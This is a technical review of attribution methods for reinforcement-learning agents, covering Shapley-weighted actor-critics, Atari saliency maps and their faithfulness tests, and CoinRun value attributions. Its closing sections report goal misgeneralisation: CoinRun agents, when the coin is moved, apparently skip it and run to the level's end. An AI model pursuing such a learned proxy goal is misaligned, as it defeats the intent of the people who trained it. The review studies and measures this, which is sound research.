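| RSA2C without SHAP | −719 | 264 | 954 |
| Earlier kernel actor-critic | −900 | 225 | 965 |
| SAC | −161 | 314 | 3,764 |
| PPO | −205 | 202 | 677 |

The Shapley weights improved performance greatly on the pendulum, slightly on the two-legged walker and not at all on the four-legged one, where SAC scored almost four times as high as any kernel method. With moderate sensor noise (variance 0.01) on the two-legged walker, RSA2C scored about 270 and SAC 252, but RSA2C's score dropped below 50 with heavy noise.

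The pendulum weights carried something useful for learning, since equal weights did far worse. This doesn't establish that the attributions are true, because the weights could have helped for a reason unrelated to how the critic arrives at its estimate. Two of the pendulum's features, the sine and cosine of its angle, run from −1 to 1, while its angular velocity runs from −8 to 8. With equal weights, the largest squared difference in velocity is 256 and the largest in either of the others is 4, so velocity can dominate the comparison. Any weights that reduced velocity's influence might therefore have helped, and in the marginal version velocity gets the lowest attribution. Fixed weights that only put the features on a common scale, and the real Shapley weights shuffled among the features, would both be better controls than equal weights.

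The two versions of RSA2C are further evidence that performance is a weak test. Early in training, the marginal version ranked the cosine first and the sine last, while the conditional version emphasised the sine, yet their final returns differed by only 2 points. Li and colleagues gave a physical explanation for each pattern: the cosine and velocity determine whether the pendulum can build up momentum, and the sine gives the direction of the swing. Both explanations are sensible, but almost any ranking of three such features could be explained as sensibly. The weights must also be positive, so training can't take into account whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate.

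### Applied studies, 2019 to 2022

Engineers had been applying Shapley values to trained agents for several years before these methods appeared. Beechey and Şimşek list eleven such studies, eight of which explain behaviour and only three predictions. The following four show the range:

- Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) explained the behaviour of an agent that controls traffic signals.
- Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2020) explained the predictions of an agent for emergency control of a power grid, and a longer paper followed in 2021.
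- Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) explained the behaviour of an agent for longitudinal control, which means accelerating and braking a vehicle.
- Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2022) explained the behaviour of a robot that manipulates a lever, and compared marginal with causal Shapley values.

Only the power-grid study explains value estimates, so the other three don't show what critics respond to. This difference is easy to miss because some of the studies share a task. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) also studied traffic signals but explained predictions, so a high score for queue length would mean different things in the two traffic studies.

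The removal rule matters in all four tasks because physical laws make the measurements depend on one another. Voltages at neighbouring points of a grid tend to fall together, and a robot's lever moves when its gripper pushes it. Marginal removal therefore runs the network on combinations of measurements that the equipment can't produce.

The robot study uses causal Shapley values, an alternative to marginal and conditional removal. These values rely on a diagram of which quantities cause which, so their accuracy depends on the diagram's. Setting a known feature changes the missing features it causes, but not the features that cause it. If the diagram shows that the gripper moves the lever, the gripper also gets credit for its effect through the lever, whereas marginal removal credits only its direct effect on the network's output.

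In applications like these, agreement with what engineers already know is weak support for an attribution, because a grid engineer would expect low voltage to matter whatever the network had learned. A better check is to change one measurement in the simulator and see whether the output responds as the attribution suggests. The result still needs careful interpretation, since a Shapley value averages over many subsets of inputs and doesn't predict the effect of any single change.

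### SILVER and ReShap

Recent work has tried to turn attributions into a simplified policy that a person can read. SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) computes the Shapley values of the policy in many states and groups states with similar values. It then looks for points on the boundary between two groups, where the policy should favor neither of two actions, and fits a linear rule to those points. It worked on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

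Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to Atari games. A network compresses each stack of frames into 16 features. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, the method forms nine groups and finds one boundary point for each pair of groups, 36 in all. It converts each point back into a state and records the action the original policy takes there. It then fits a decision tree or a regression to those actions.

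Two steps in this procedure look weak. Converting Shapley values back into a state isn't generally possible, because different states can have the same Shapley values. And 36 examples are very few for a rule that has to choose among nine actions using 16 features. The resulting trees are also hard to read. One begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, and a reader would have to find out what feature 12 represents.

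*ReShap* drops the boundary points and fits the simplified policy to all the states and actions recorded over 1,000 episodes. Decision trees generally did better than linear or logistic regression. The Shapley values no longer affect the fit and serve only to describe the original policy. For one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents, they were almost zero for all 16 features because the agent took the same action in every recorded state, which left no variation to attribute to the features.

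Both Atari papers also define w(C) for a deterministic policy as an average of the actions. This makes sense for two actions coded as −1 and 1, but with nine numbered joystick moves it would repeat the error of averaging "left" and "right" into "brake". Their second formula avoids the problem by averaging the probability of one action.

SILVER and its successors explain policies, using trees and regressions to predict which action an agent will take. They do not explain critics, which estimate the expected reward from a state.

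## What have maps of Atari critics shown, and do they pass tests?

The best-known attributions for critics are saliency maps of Atari games, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect the value estimate. Researchers have made these maps by computing gradients, blurring patches of the screen or deleting whole objects, and have used them to support claims about what an agent has learned. The networks date from 2015 to 2021 and are small, usually with three or four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), so the claims and the tests of them may not apply to much larger agents.

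### Gradient maps of value and advantage

Wang and colleagues built a "duelling" network, which splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream outputs a single number for the value of the state, and the other outputs one advantage for each action. The network combines them into action values:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/m) Σ_b A(s,b),

where m is the number of actions. Having two streams makes it possible to draw two maps. Each map shows the absolute size of the gradient at every pixel, |∂V/∂x_i| for the value and |∂A(s,a*)/∂x_i| for the advantage of the best action a*.

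In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the displayed score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was directly in front. Wang and colleagues explained that steering hardly matters on an empty road, whereas a car on the horizon can affect later rewards. This is plausible, but the paper shows only two moments of play and doesn't test the explanation, for instance by removing the distant car.

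The streams' names are also slightly misleading. Averaging the equation over all actions cancels the advantage terms, which shows that the value stream outputs the average of the action values. With three actions worth 10, 10 and 4, it outputs 8, although an agent that takes the best action can expect 10. A car directly ahead could therefore lower the "value" just by making one action bad, even if the agent would never take that action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V and A lose their original meaning when the average is subtracted, but they chose this method because it made training more stable.

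A related problem is that a gradient map of the advantage stream's raw output can highlight pixels that have no influence on any action value. This is because adding the same number to every advantage leaves every Q unchanged, even if that number depends on the screen. Subtracting the average advantage before taking the gradient would avoid this.

### Blur maps of actor and critic

To score one location of the current frame I, Greydanus and colleagues replaced the frame with

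I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × blur(I),

calculated pixel by pixel, where the mask M is largest at the chosen location and fades with distance. The score of that location for the critic is

S_V = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]².

For the actor, the score is half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs for all actions, before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

Squaring the change in V discards its sign. If blurring an enemy raises V from 10 to 11 and blurring a bonus lowers it from 10 to 9, both score 0.5, and the map can't show which one is good for the agent. Squaring also exaggerates large effects, since a location that changes V by 0.1 scores 0.005, a hundredth as much as one that changes it by 1. Blurring a large black area changes nothing, so empty space scores zero even if the critic's estimate depends on its being empty.

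Greydanus and colleagues watched videos of these maps for agents that played better than humans. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the kill shot, it highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfit to this opponent.

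The network's memory may explain the low score. Only the current frame is blurred, and the memory may already hold enough information about the ball's path that the agent doesn't need to see where the ball is now. As with the two keys, the low score would then show that the agent could do without the current image of the ball, not that it ignored the ball.

In Space Invaders, the maps appeared to show an agent tracking a target. The actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted the critic's highlight as anticipation of the reward. That interpretation requires the alien to raise V, but the score is squared, so it can't show whether the alien raises or lowers V.

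In Breakout, good players tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it. The critic's map showed little at first. Then, within 20 frames, the far left of the wall lit up, and it stayed lit for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

They also ran an experiment with a known right answer. They added a row of hint pixels to the top of each frame, encoding the action a strong expert agent would most probably take. Some agents learned to copy the expert from these frames, while control agents learned from frames with random hints. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels only for the agents that had learned to rely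 on them.

This is better evidence than the videos, but mainly for maps of the actor, because the hints encoded actions and the agents learned by imitation. An equivalent test for a critic would plant a cue that predicts the return.

### Object maps

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored whole objects instead of locations. Their program finds objects by template matching, which means comparing a small picture of a ghost or a pellet with every part of the screen. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and calculates

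w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a),

where a is the chosen action and s_o is the screen without the object. This is ordinary occlusion, but it keeps the sign. A positive w marks a "good" object and a negative w a "bad" one, a rule that also appears in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Removing a whole object sometimes produces a screen the game could draw, such as a Pac-Man maze with one fewer pellet, so the network is less likely to receive an impossible input.

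Iyer and colleagues go further and say that a good object gives the agent future reward. The score shows only that the estimate is higher with the object on the screen. An icon for a spare life could score well without giving any reward, because it indicates that the game will last longer. Because the scores explain Q for one action, they can also credit an object that has no effect on the choice of action, like the fuel at the fork.

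### How often did researchers check their claims?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited the main mapping methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Of these claims, 21 relied on gradient maps, 11 on blur maps, 5 on object maps and 9 on attention maps, which show weights that some networks calculate for different parts of the screen. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further evidence.

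The list includes the Enduro explanation and eight claims from the blur maps, including the one about the tracked target. None of these claims was tested with a follow-up experiment. Some claims would be hard to test. One paper said that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and another said that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal.

One of the three exceptions used a simple check. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and stayed on the same path.

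Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it, namely that a map highlights certain objects because the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then tested three such claims with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a program move or change any object. The game itself draws the altered frames, unlike frames with blurred patches. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made gradient, blur and object maps for both.

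#### Moving the tunnel

The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Reflecting the ball, the paddle and the bricks together didn't produce a reflected map either.

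This result counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. But an agent that always digs in the same place during training could learn to aim only at that tunnel, and its map would fail this test too. The result shows that the explanation was too general, but the original map may still be accurate about what affected the network's output in the original frame.

#### Changing the score

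In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used the displayed score to choose its route. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 steps.

All four changes altered the agent's rewards by different amounts, often because the agent died early. The brightness of the score on the maps stayed close to its original pattern throughout. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps don't determine the agent's behaviour, since similar maps accompanied very different results.

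The same experiment also partly supports the maps. They indicated that the network was sensitive to the score, and changing the score did change how well the agent played. They did not show how much each change would matter, but a map made from one kind of change, such as deleting the score, could hardly be expected to predict that.

For object maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were 0.27, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.12. The paper describes all but one as insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, so the relationship is weak rather than absent. Part of it may be an artefact, because the researchers set the brightness to zero after an agent died, which is also when its reward stopped growing.

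#### Moving the enemies

The third claim was based on viewing the maps, where enemies seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was significant.

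In blur maps, nearer enemies did tend to be brighter during ordinary play. All five correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32 and highly significant, though the paper also describes this result as no correlation. Distance accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in brightness, and moving the enemies had a significant effect for only one of the five. People who watched the videos got the impression of a much stronger relationship than the data justified.

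Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but can't explain it without further experiments. Greydanus and colleagues provide a good example of exploration. Their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps highlighted corridors but not ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the reward function, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

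### Randomising the network

Those interventions require someone to guess what the agent has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, used two tests that don't. They applied them to five methods that alter the screen and observe the output:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time with a single colour.
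- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA, the method that separates reasons for an action from reasons for the state's value, used small black circles here.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times and scores a pixel by the average output when it is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as KernelSHAP does with different weights.

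None of them computes Shapley values or integrated gradients. The agents were Q-learning networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout.

The first test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change greatly. If it stays the same, it probably reflects the picture more than the network. Adebayo and co-workers introduced this test for image classifiers in 2018. Huber and colleagues ran it on 1,000 states from each game and used three similarity measures to compare the maps from before and after the randomization.

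Most methods passed. LIME's maps stayed similar on the measure that responds to edges, probably because LIME used the same segments each time, so the edges between them didn't move.

Noise Sensitivity was the exception, since randomising the output layer changed its maps relatively little. Huber and colleagues traced this to the actor's formula, which adds up the squared changes for all actions. When they measured only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the learned parameters. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. The critic's formula avoids the problem because it uses a single output, but the critic's maps might still fail the test, since Huber and colleagues tested only networks that output action values.

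Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Huber and colleagues say that the test identifies methods that don't work at all but doesn't measure how well the others work.

### Uncovering the most important pixels

The second test measures faithfulness. It starts with a completely hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels (about 1.2 per cent) at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the network is run on the screen. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the output for the original action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

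Huber and colleagues recorded two outputs, one for state value and one for action value. For state value, they divided the chosen action's Q-value by its Q-value on the full screen. This isn't the output of a separate critic, but state value usually makes up most of Q. For action value, they used the advantage. They hid the screen with black and with random colours, so each method received four scores per game. To compare the methods fairly, they first tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept the best ones that took no more than three seconds per map.

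The table shows the mean areas for Ms. Pac-Man over 1,000 states. Huber and colleagues added the grey and blurred versions after seeing the first results.

| Method | State value, black | Action value, black | State value, random | Action value, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
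| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Huber and colleagues found that SARFA worked best for action values, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were better suited to state values. When parts of the image were hidden with black, SARFA had the highest action-value score in three of the four games. Occlusion had the highest state-value score in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME had the highest in the other two. With random colours, only the grey version of Occlusion scored higher than RISE on state value in three games. Breakout differed from most of these patterns, and LIME had the highest score there on most measures.

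This division fits the methods' designs, since only SARFA cancels changes that affect every action equally. For example, every other method regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good indicator of how the game is going but little help in choosing the next move. Huber and colleagues didn't see the score highlighted in any SARFA map they examined.

The colour used to hide pixels affected scores at least as much as the choice of method. Changing Occlusion's squares from black to grey lowered its state-value score from 3.08 to 0.32 when the test used black, and raised it from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used random colours. Blurring is meant to avoid dependence on a colour, but its results were just as specific to the kind of perturbation. Huber and colleagues therefore warn that a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one kind of perturbation. When the test used random colours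 and measured action values, a random map beat all the original methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

The test also has weaknesses. The areas vary widely around their means, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for Occlusion's mean of 3.08. An area above 1 also seems to mean that the network assigned higher values to the partly hidden screens than to the complete one, which is an odd result to count as success. The agents sometimes assigned even a fully hidden screen a higher value than the original. These screens are unlike anything in training, so the test, like marginal removal, relies on the network's response to impossible inputs. It can show that a map predicts the network's response to black or random pixels, but removing a ghost is a better way to learn what happens when it disappears.

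Chen and colleagues instead tested attributions on natural screens, by checking how often the features' "votes" reproduced the agent's real action. They used between 6,000 and 7,419 frames per game from two versions of Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. Occlusion gave the best match in most cases, and neither plain gradients nor integrated gradients did better overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients suffered because their baseline, an input of all zeros, wasn't a meaningful state, and neither were some of the inputs on the path from it. The result is therefore evidence against that baseline more than against integrated gradients.

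### Do the maps help people?

A map can be faithful and still be useless to its reader. Huber and colleagues caution that user studies may measure only how persuasive a map looks, and an unfaithful map can be persuasive.

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on planted hints and a control agent that didn't, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 35.5 per cent chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with maps, 58.1 per cent did. The improvement is substantial, but everyone saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. The task also suited the method, because the hint pixels formed a conspicuous spot with no role in the game.

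Iyer and colleagues gave 40 people a harder task, which was to predict Pac-Man's next move after a short clip of Ms. Pac-Man. After the clip, half saw screenshots and half saw object maps. They were right 56.5 per cent of the time with screenshots and 58.0 per cent with maps, which isn't a significant difference. The map group didn't see the screenshots, and the maps didn't show walls or identify objects, so equal accuracy isn't necessarily a failure. In one clip, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

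Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and built a simple strategy game in which an agent chooses one of four objects to attack. The agent learned a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones, and chose actions based on their sum. A bar chart could therefore show how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. For each bar, saliency maps showed how the estimate responded to changes in an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering the object's health by 30 per cent.

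The researchers divided participants into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw its choice, with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, seeing bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012) and seeing maps made a marginal one (p = 0.086). Accuracy at predicting the agent's choices varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 study that made a similar comparison between object maps and reward bars.

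The two explanations helped people notice different things. Of the 15 participants who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the maps. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the value estimates. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy and would never choose to hit a friend later. Anderson and colleagues attributed this to the training method, which had included the agent's random exploratory moves in its estimates. The bars showed the exaggerated penalty directly, whereas a map of the same estimate would show which objects affected it but not that it was too large.

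## What did value attribution reveal in CoinRun, and did it hold when the coin was moved?

The Atari maps attribute a critic's estimate to pixels or to objects on the screen. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues attributed it to the units of a hidden layer instead, and found that some units responded to particular objects. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right, avoiding hazards, to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The coin's attribution was usually positive. A year later, another team moved the coin elsewhere in the level, and the agent ran past it.

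### The game and its critic

A program builds each CoinRun level at random from platforms, boxes, lava pits, stationary buzzsaws and moving enemies, so an agent trained on many levels can't rely on a memorised route. The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time and has no memory of earlier frames. Two small squares in the top left corner indicate the character's speed, which a single frame wouldn't otherwise show. Hilton and colleagues trained the network for about 2 billion steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm. The actor and critic shared every layer except the last.

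The coin provides the only reward, and touching it ends the level. If the reward counts as 1 and the agent reaches the coin after T more steps, the return is 0.999^T, because the discount factor is 0.999. If the agent dies first, the return is 0. The value function is therefore

V(s) = (probability of reaching the coin from s) × (average of 0.999^T when it does).

V is roughly the chance of finishing the level, but it also rises as the end gets closer. An agent certain to reach the coin in 100 steps has a V of about 0.90, and so does an agent with a 90 per cent chance of getting it on the next step. Any sign that the level is nearly over is therefore useful to the critic, whether or not that sign is the coin.

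### From attributions to object detectors

Hilton and colleagues worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers. It has 32 channels, each of which looks for one visual pattern at every position in the frame. Write A(x) for the layer's activations in frame x and F for the rest of the network up to the critic's output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). They applied integrated gradients along a straight line from activations of zero to A(x), which gives activation j the attribution

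A_j(x) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂A_j (αA(x)) dα.

In theory these attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), but in practice the sum is slightly off because the team approximated the integral with only ten points.

Zero is easier to justify as a baseline for this layer than for pixels, because a unit outputs zero when it doesn't detect its pattern, and F(0) was of the same order of magnitude as the average value estimate. But probably no screen in the game would set the whole layer to zero, so the path still starts from an input that the later layers never received in training.

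The result is a separate number for every channel at every position, far too many to read. To condense them, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and arranged the attributions in a matrix X, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

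X ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a fixed mixture of channels, called a direction, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the team split each row of attributions into its positive and negative parts. For example, a position with +2 for one channel and −1 for another becomes two rows, (2, 0) and (0, 1).

The procedure does not specify any objects, so the researchers named the directions afterwards by looking at the patches of real frames where each direction was most active. When they reduced the layer to four directions, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to both enemies moving right and the agent's own character. Each direction consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

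Factorising the activations also gave recognisable directions, but Hilton and colleagues preferred to factorise the attributions, because a unit can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the estimate. The attributions were very concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total, ignoring signs. The team could therefore give each direction a colour, overlay the colours on the game and watch what raised or lowered V as the agent played.

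### Two false detections

The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and the overlay helped explain some of these failures. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it couldn't account for the hidden buzzsaw, and the character drifted too far to the right to avoid it when it reappeared. Hilton and colleagues say they picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the method can explain a failure.

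The team also looked for errors in the critic by searching for steps with an unusually high or low generalised advantage estimate, a weighted sum of the prediction errors δ over the steps that follow. An extreme estimate means either that something unexpected happened or that the critic's prediction was inaccurate.

In one case V jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame. The attribution showed that the coin detector had responded to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another case V dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for one frame because the buzzsaw detector had responded to the agent's own character, a grey-blue figure crouching in front of a mottled background. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the character received the larger share of the attribution. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

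This is a good use of attribution because explaining why the estimate changed doesn't require the estimate to be right. The buzzsaw frame also shows a limit, since most directions received sizeable positive and negative attributions at once, and part of the total fell outside all the named directions. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

### Removing a detector

A label such as "buzzsaw detector" makes a prediction that one can test: without the detector, the agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. To remove a direction v, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by

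P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This deletes whatever part of the activations lies along v before the next layer can use it. Since each direction was almost a single channel, the edit amounts to switching that channel off. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by the object that the character hit.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
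|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving-enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies had a similarly narrow effect, though collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

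The last row shows that the original network hit a buzzsaw in 32.20 per cent of levels when the team made the buzzsaws invisible. The edit therefore produced only about 39 per cent of the increase that being unable to see buzzsaws would cause. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50 per cent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the overlay doesn't label.

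The edit is much stronger evidence than agreement with a viewer's expectations, which was the only support for most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed. But it tests the detectors more than the attributions, because collisions depend on the actor, and the edit changed a layer that the actor and critic share. It confirmed that a direction found by attributing V also carried information that the actor used, but it did not show that the attributions had the right size or sign.

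Both edits also removed hazards, whose positions varied from level to level. Removing the coin direction would have been informative, because if the agent had still finished levels, that would have suggested that something other than the coin was guiding it to the end.

### The number of training levels

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the detectors were recognisable because the training levels were varied. To test this, they used seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and trained two networks on each. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether eight directions from each network were interpretable. The table shows the results averaged over the two networks and the two judges.

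| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Directions judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on, so training performance did not reveal these differences. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly throughout each level, and the attributions fell on irrelevant background details. The network seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level.

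The team drew a "diversity hypothesis" from this, which says that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. The arrangement of objects varies in CoinRun, and the layer that locates objects has clear detectors. The game has only a few colours and textures, and the team found the lower layers much harder to interpret.

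Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven, and the interpretability judgements behind it are rough. For the same 100-level network, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the directions interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The judges could partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly V rose, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear.

The scoring also combined how consistently a direction responded to the same objects with whether its effect on V made sense, so attributions to the background lowered the score. But a network that has memorised its levels may actually use the background to estimate value, so a low score could come from an accurate attribution.

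*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies two other attribution methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but each agent played only ten levels. Given the evidence above, such agents may well have memorised background details.

### Coins, walls and unexpected signs

Most attributions had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies and buzzsaws, but some did not. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

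The team's best guess was that when features appear together, the critic can divide their effect in odd ways. In their toy example, V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the coin and a long wall always appear there together. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimates in every level, so training does little to favor either one.

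In the second version, the wall correctly gets a negative attribution because this critic subtracts a point for a wall. Long walls aren't bad for the agent, though, and the minus sign doesn't mean that the critic predicts harm from them.

More levels can remove some kinds of ambiguity, but not this one, because the coin was at the end of all 100,000 levels even though every layout was different.

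### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested them on new levels with the coin in a random but accessible place. The agents still avoided hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin, collecting it only when it lay in their path, and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers also ran Hilton's published network in the changed levels, and it did the same.

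The agents kept their skills but used them to reach the end of the level instead of the coin, whereas in an ordinary failure on unfamiliar input, an agent gets stuck or dies. Koch and colleagues called this a failure of objective robustness. It is now better known as goal misgeneralisation, the term used in the revised version of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022).

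It may be slightly too strong to say that the agent ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. A standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding hazards, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

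Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agents with an agent that could not see the coin. The trained agents missed the coin less often, so it may have had some influence on their behaviour, though much less than one would expect if they were heading for it.

Once the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, they tried placing it at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the training levels, and 2 per cent was enough to reduce the failure greatly. A little variation was not enough in a maze game, where the agent had learned to go to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there. Placing the cheese at random within a region around that corner helped only gradually as the region grew, and the agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

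Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's proprietary algorithm, which produced two guesses about the reward from the changed levels without receiving rewards there. One guess was that the reward was for reaching the coin, and the other was that it was for reaching the right-hand side. The original rewards fitted both guesses equally well, so a person chose between them. Further training then raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent.

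### Attributions in the changed levels

The team that moved the coin also applied Hilton's attribution tools to the changed levels. The overlay had shown the coin as a positive influence on V in ordinary levels, but it generally no longer did when the coin was elsewhere.

The researchers then repeated the factorisation on frames from the changed levels. This time no direction represented the coin alone, but several responded to coins along with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network was still sensitive to the coin, but its response seemed to depend on the coin's surroundings. This is consistent with the false detection described earlier, where the yellow-brown shape was next to a wall, as the real coin usually was.

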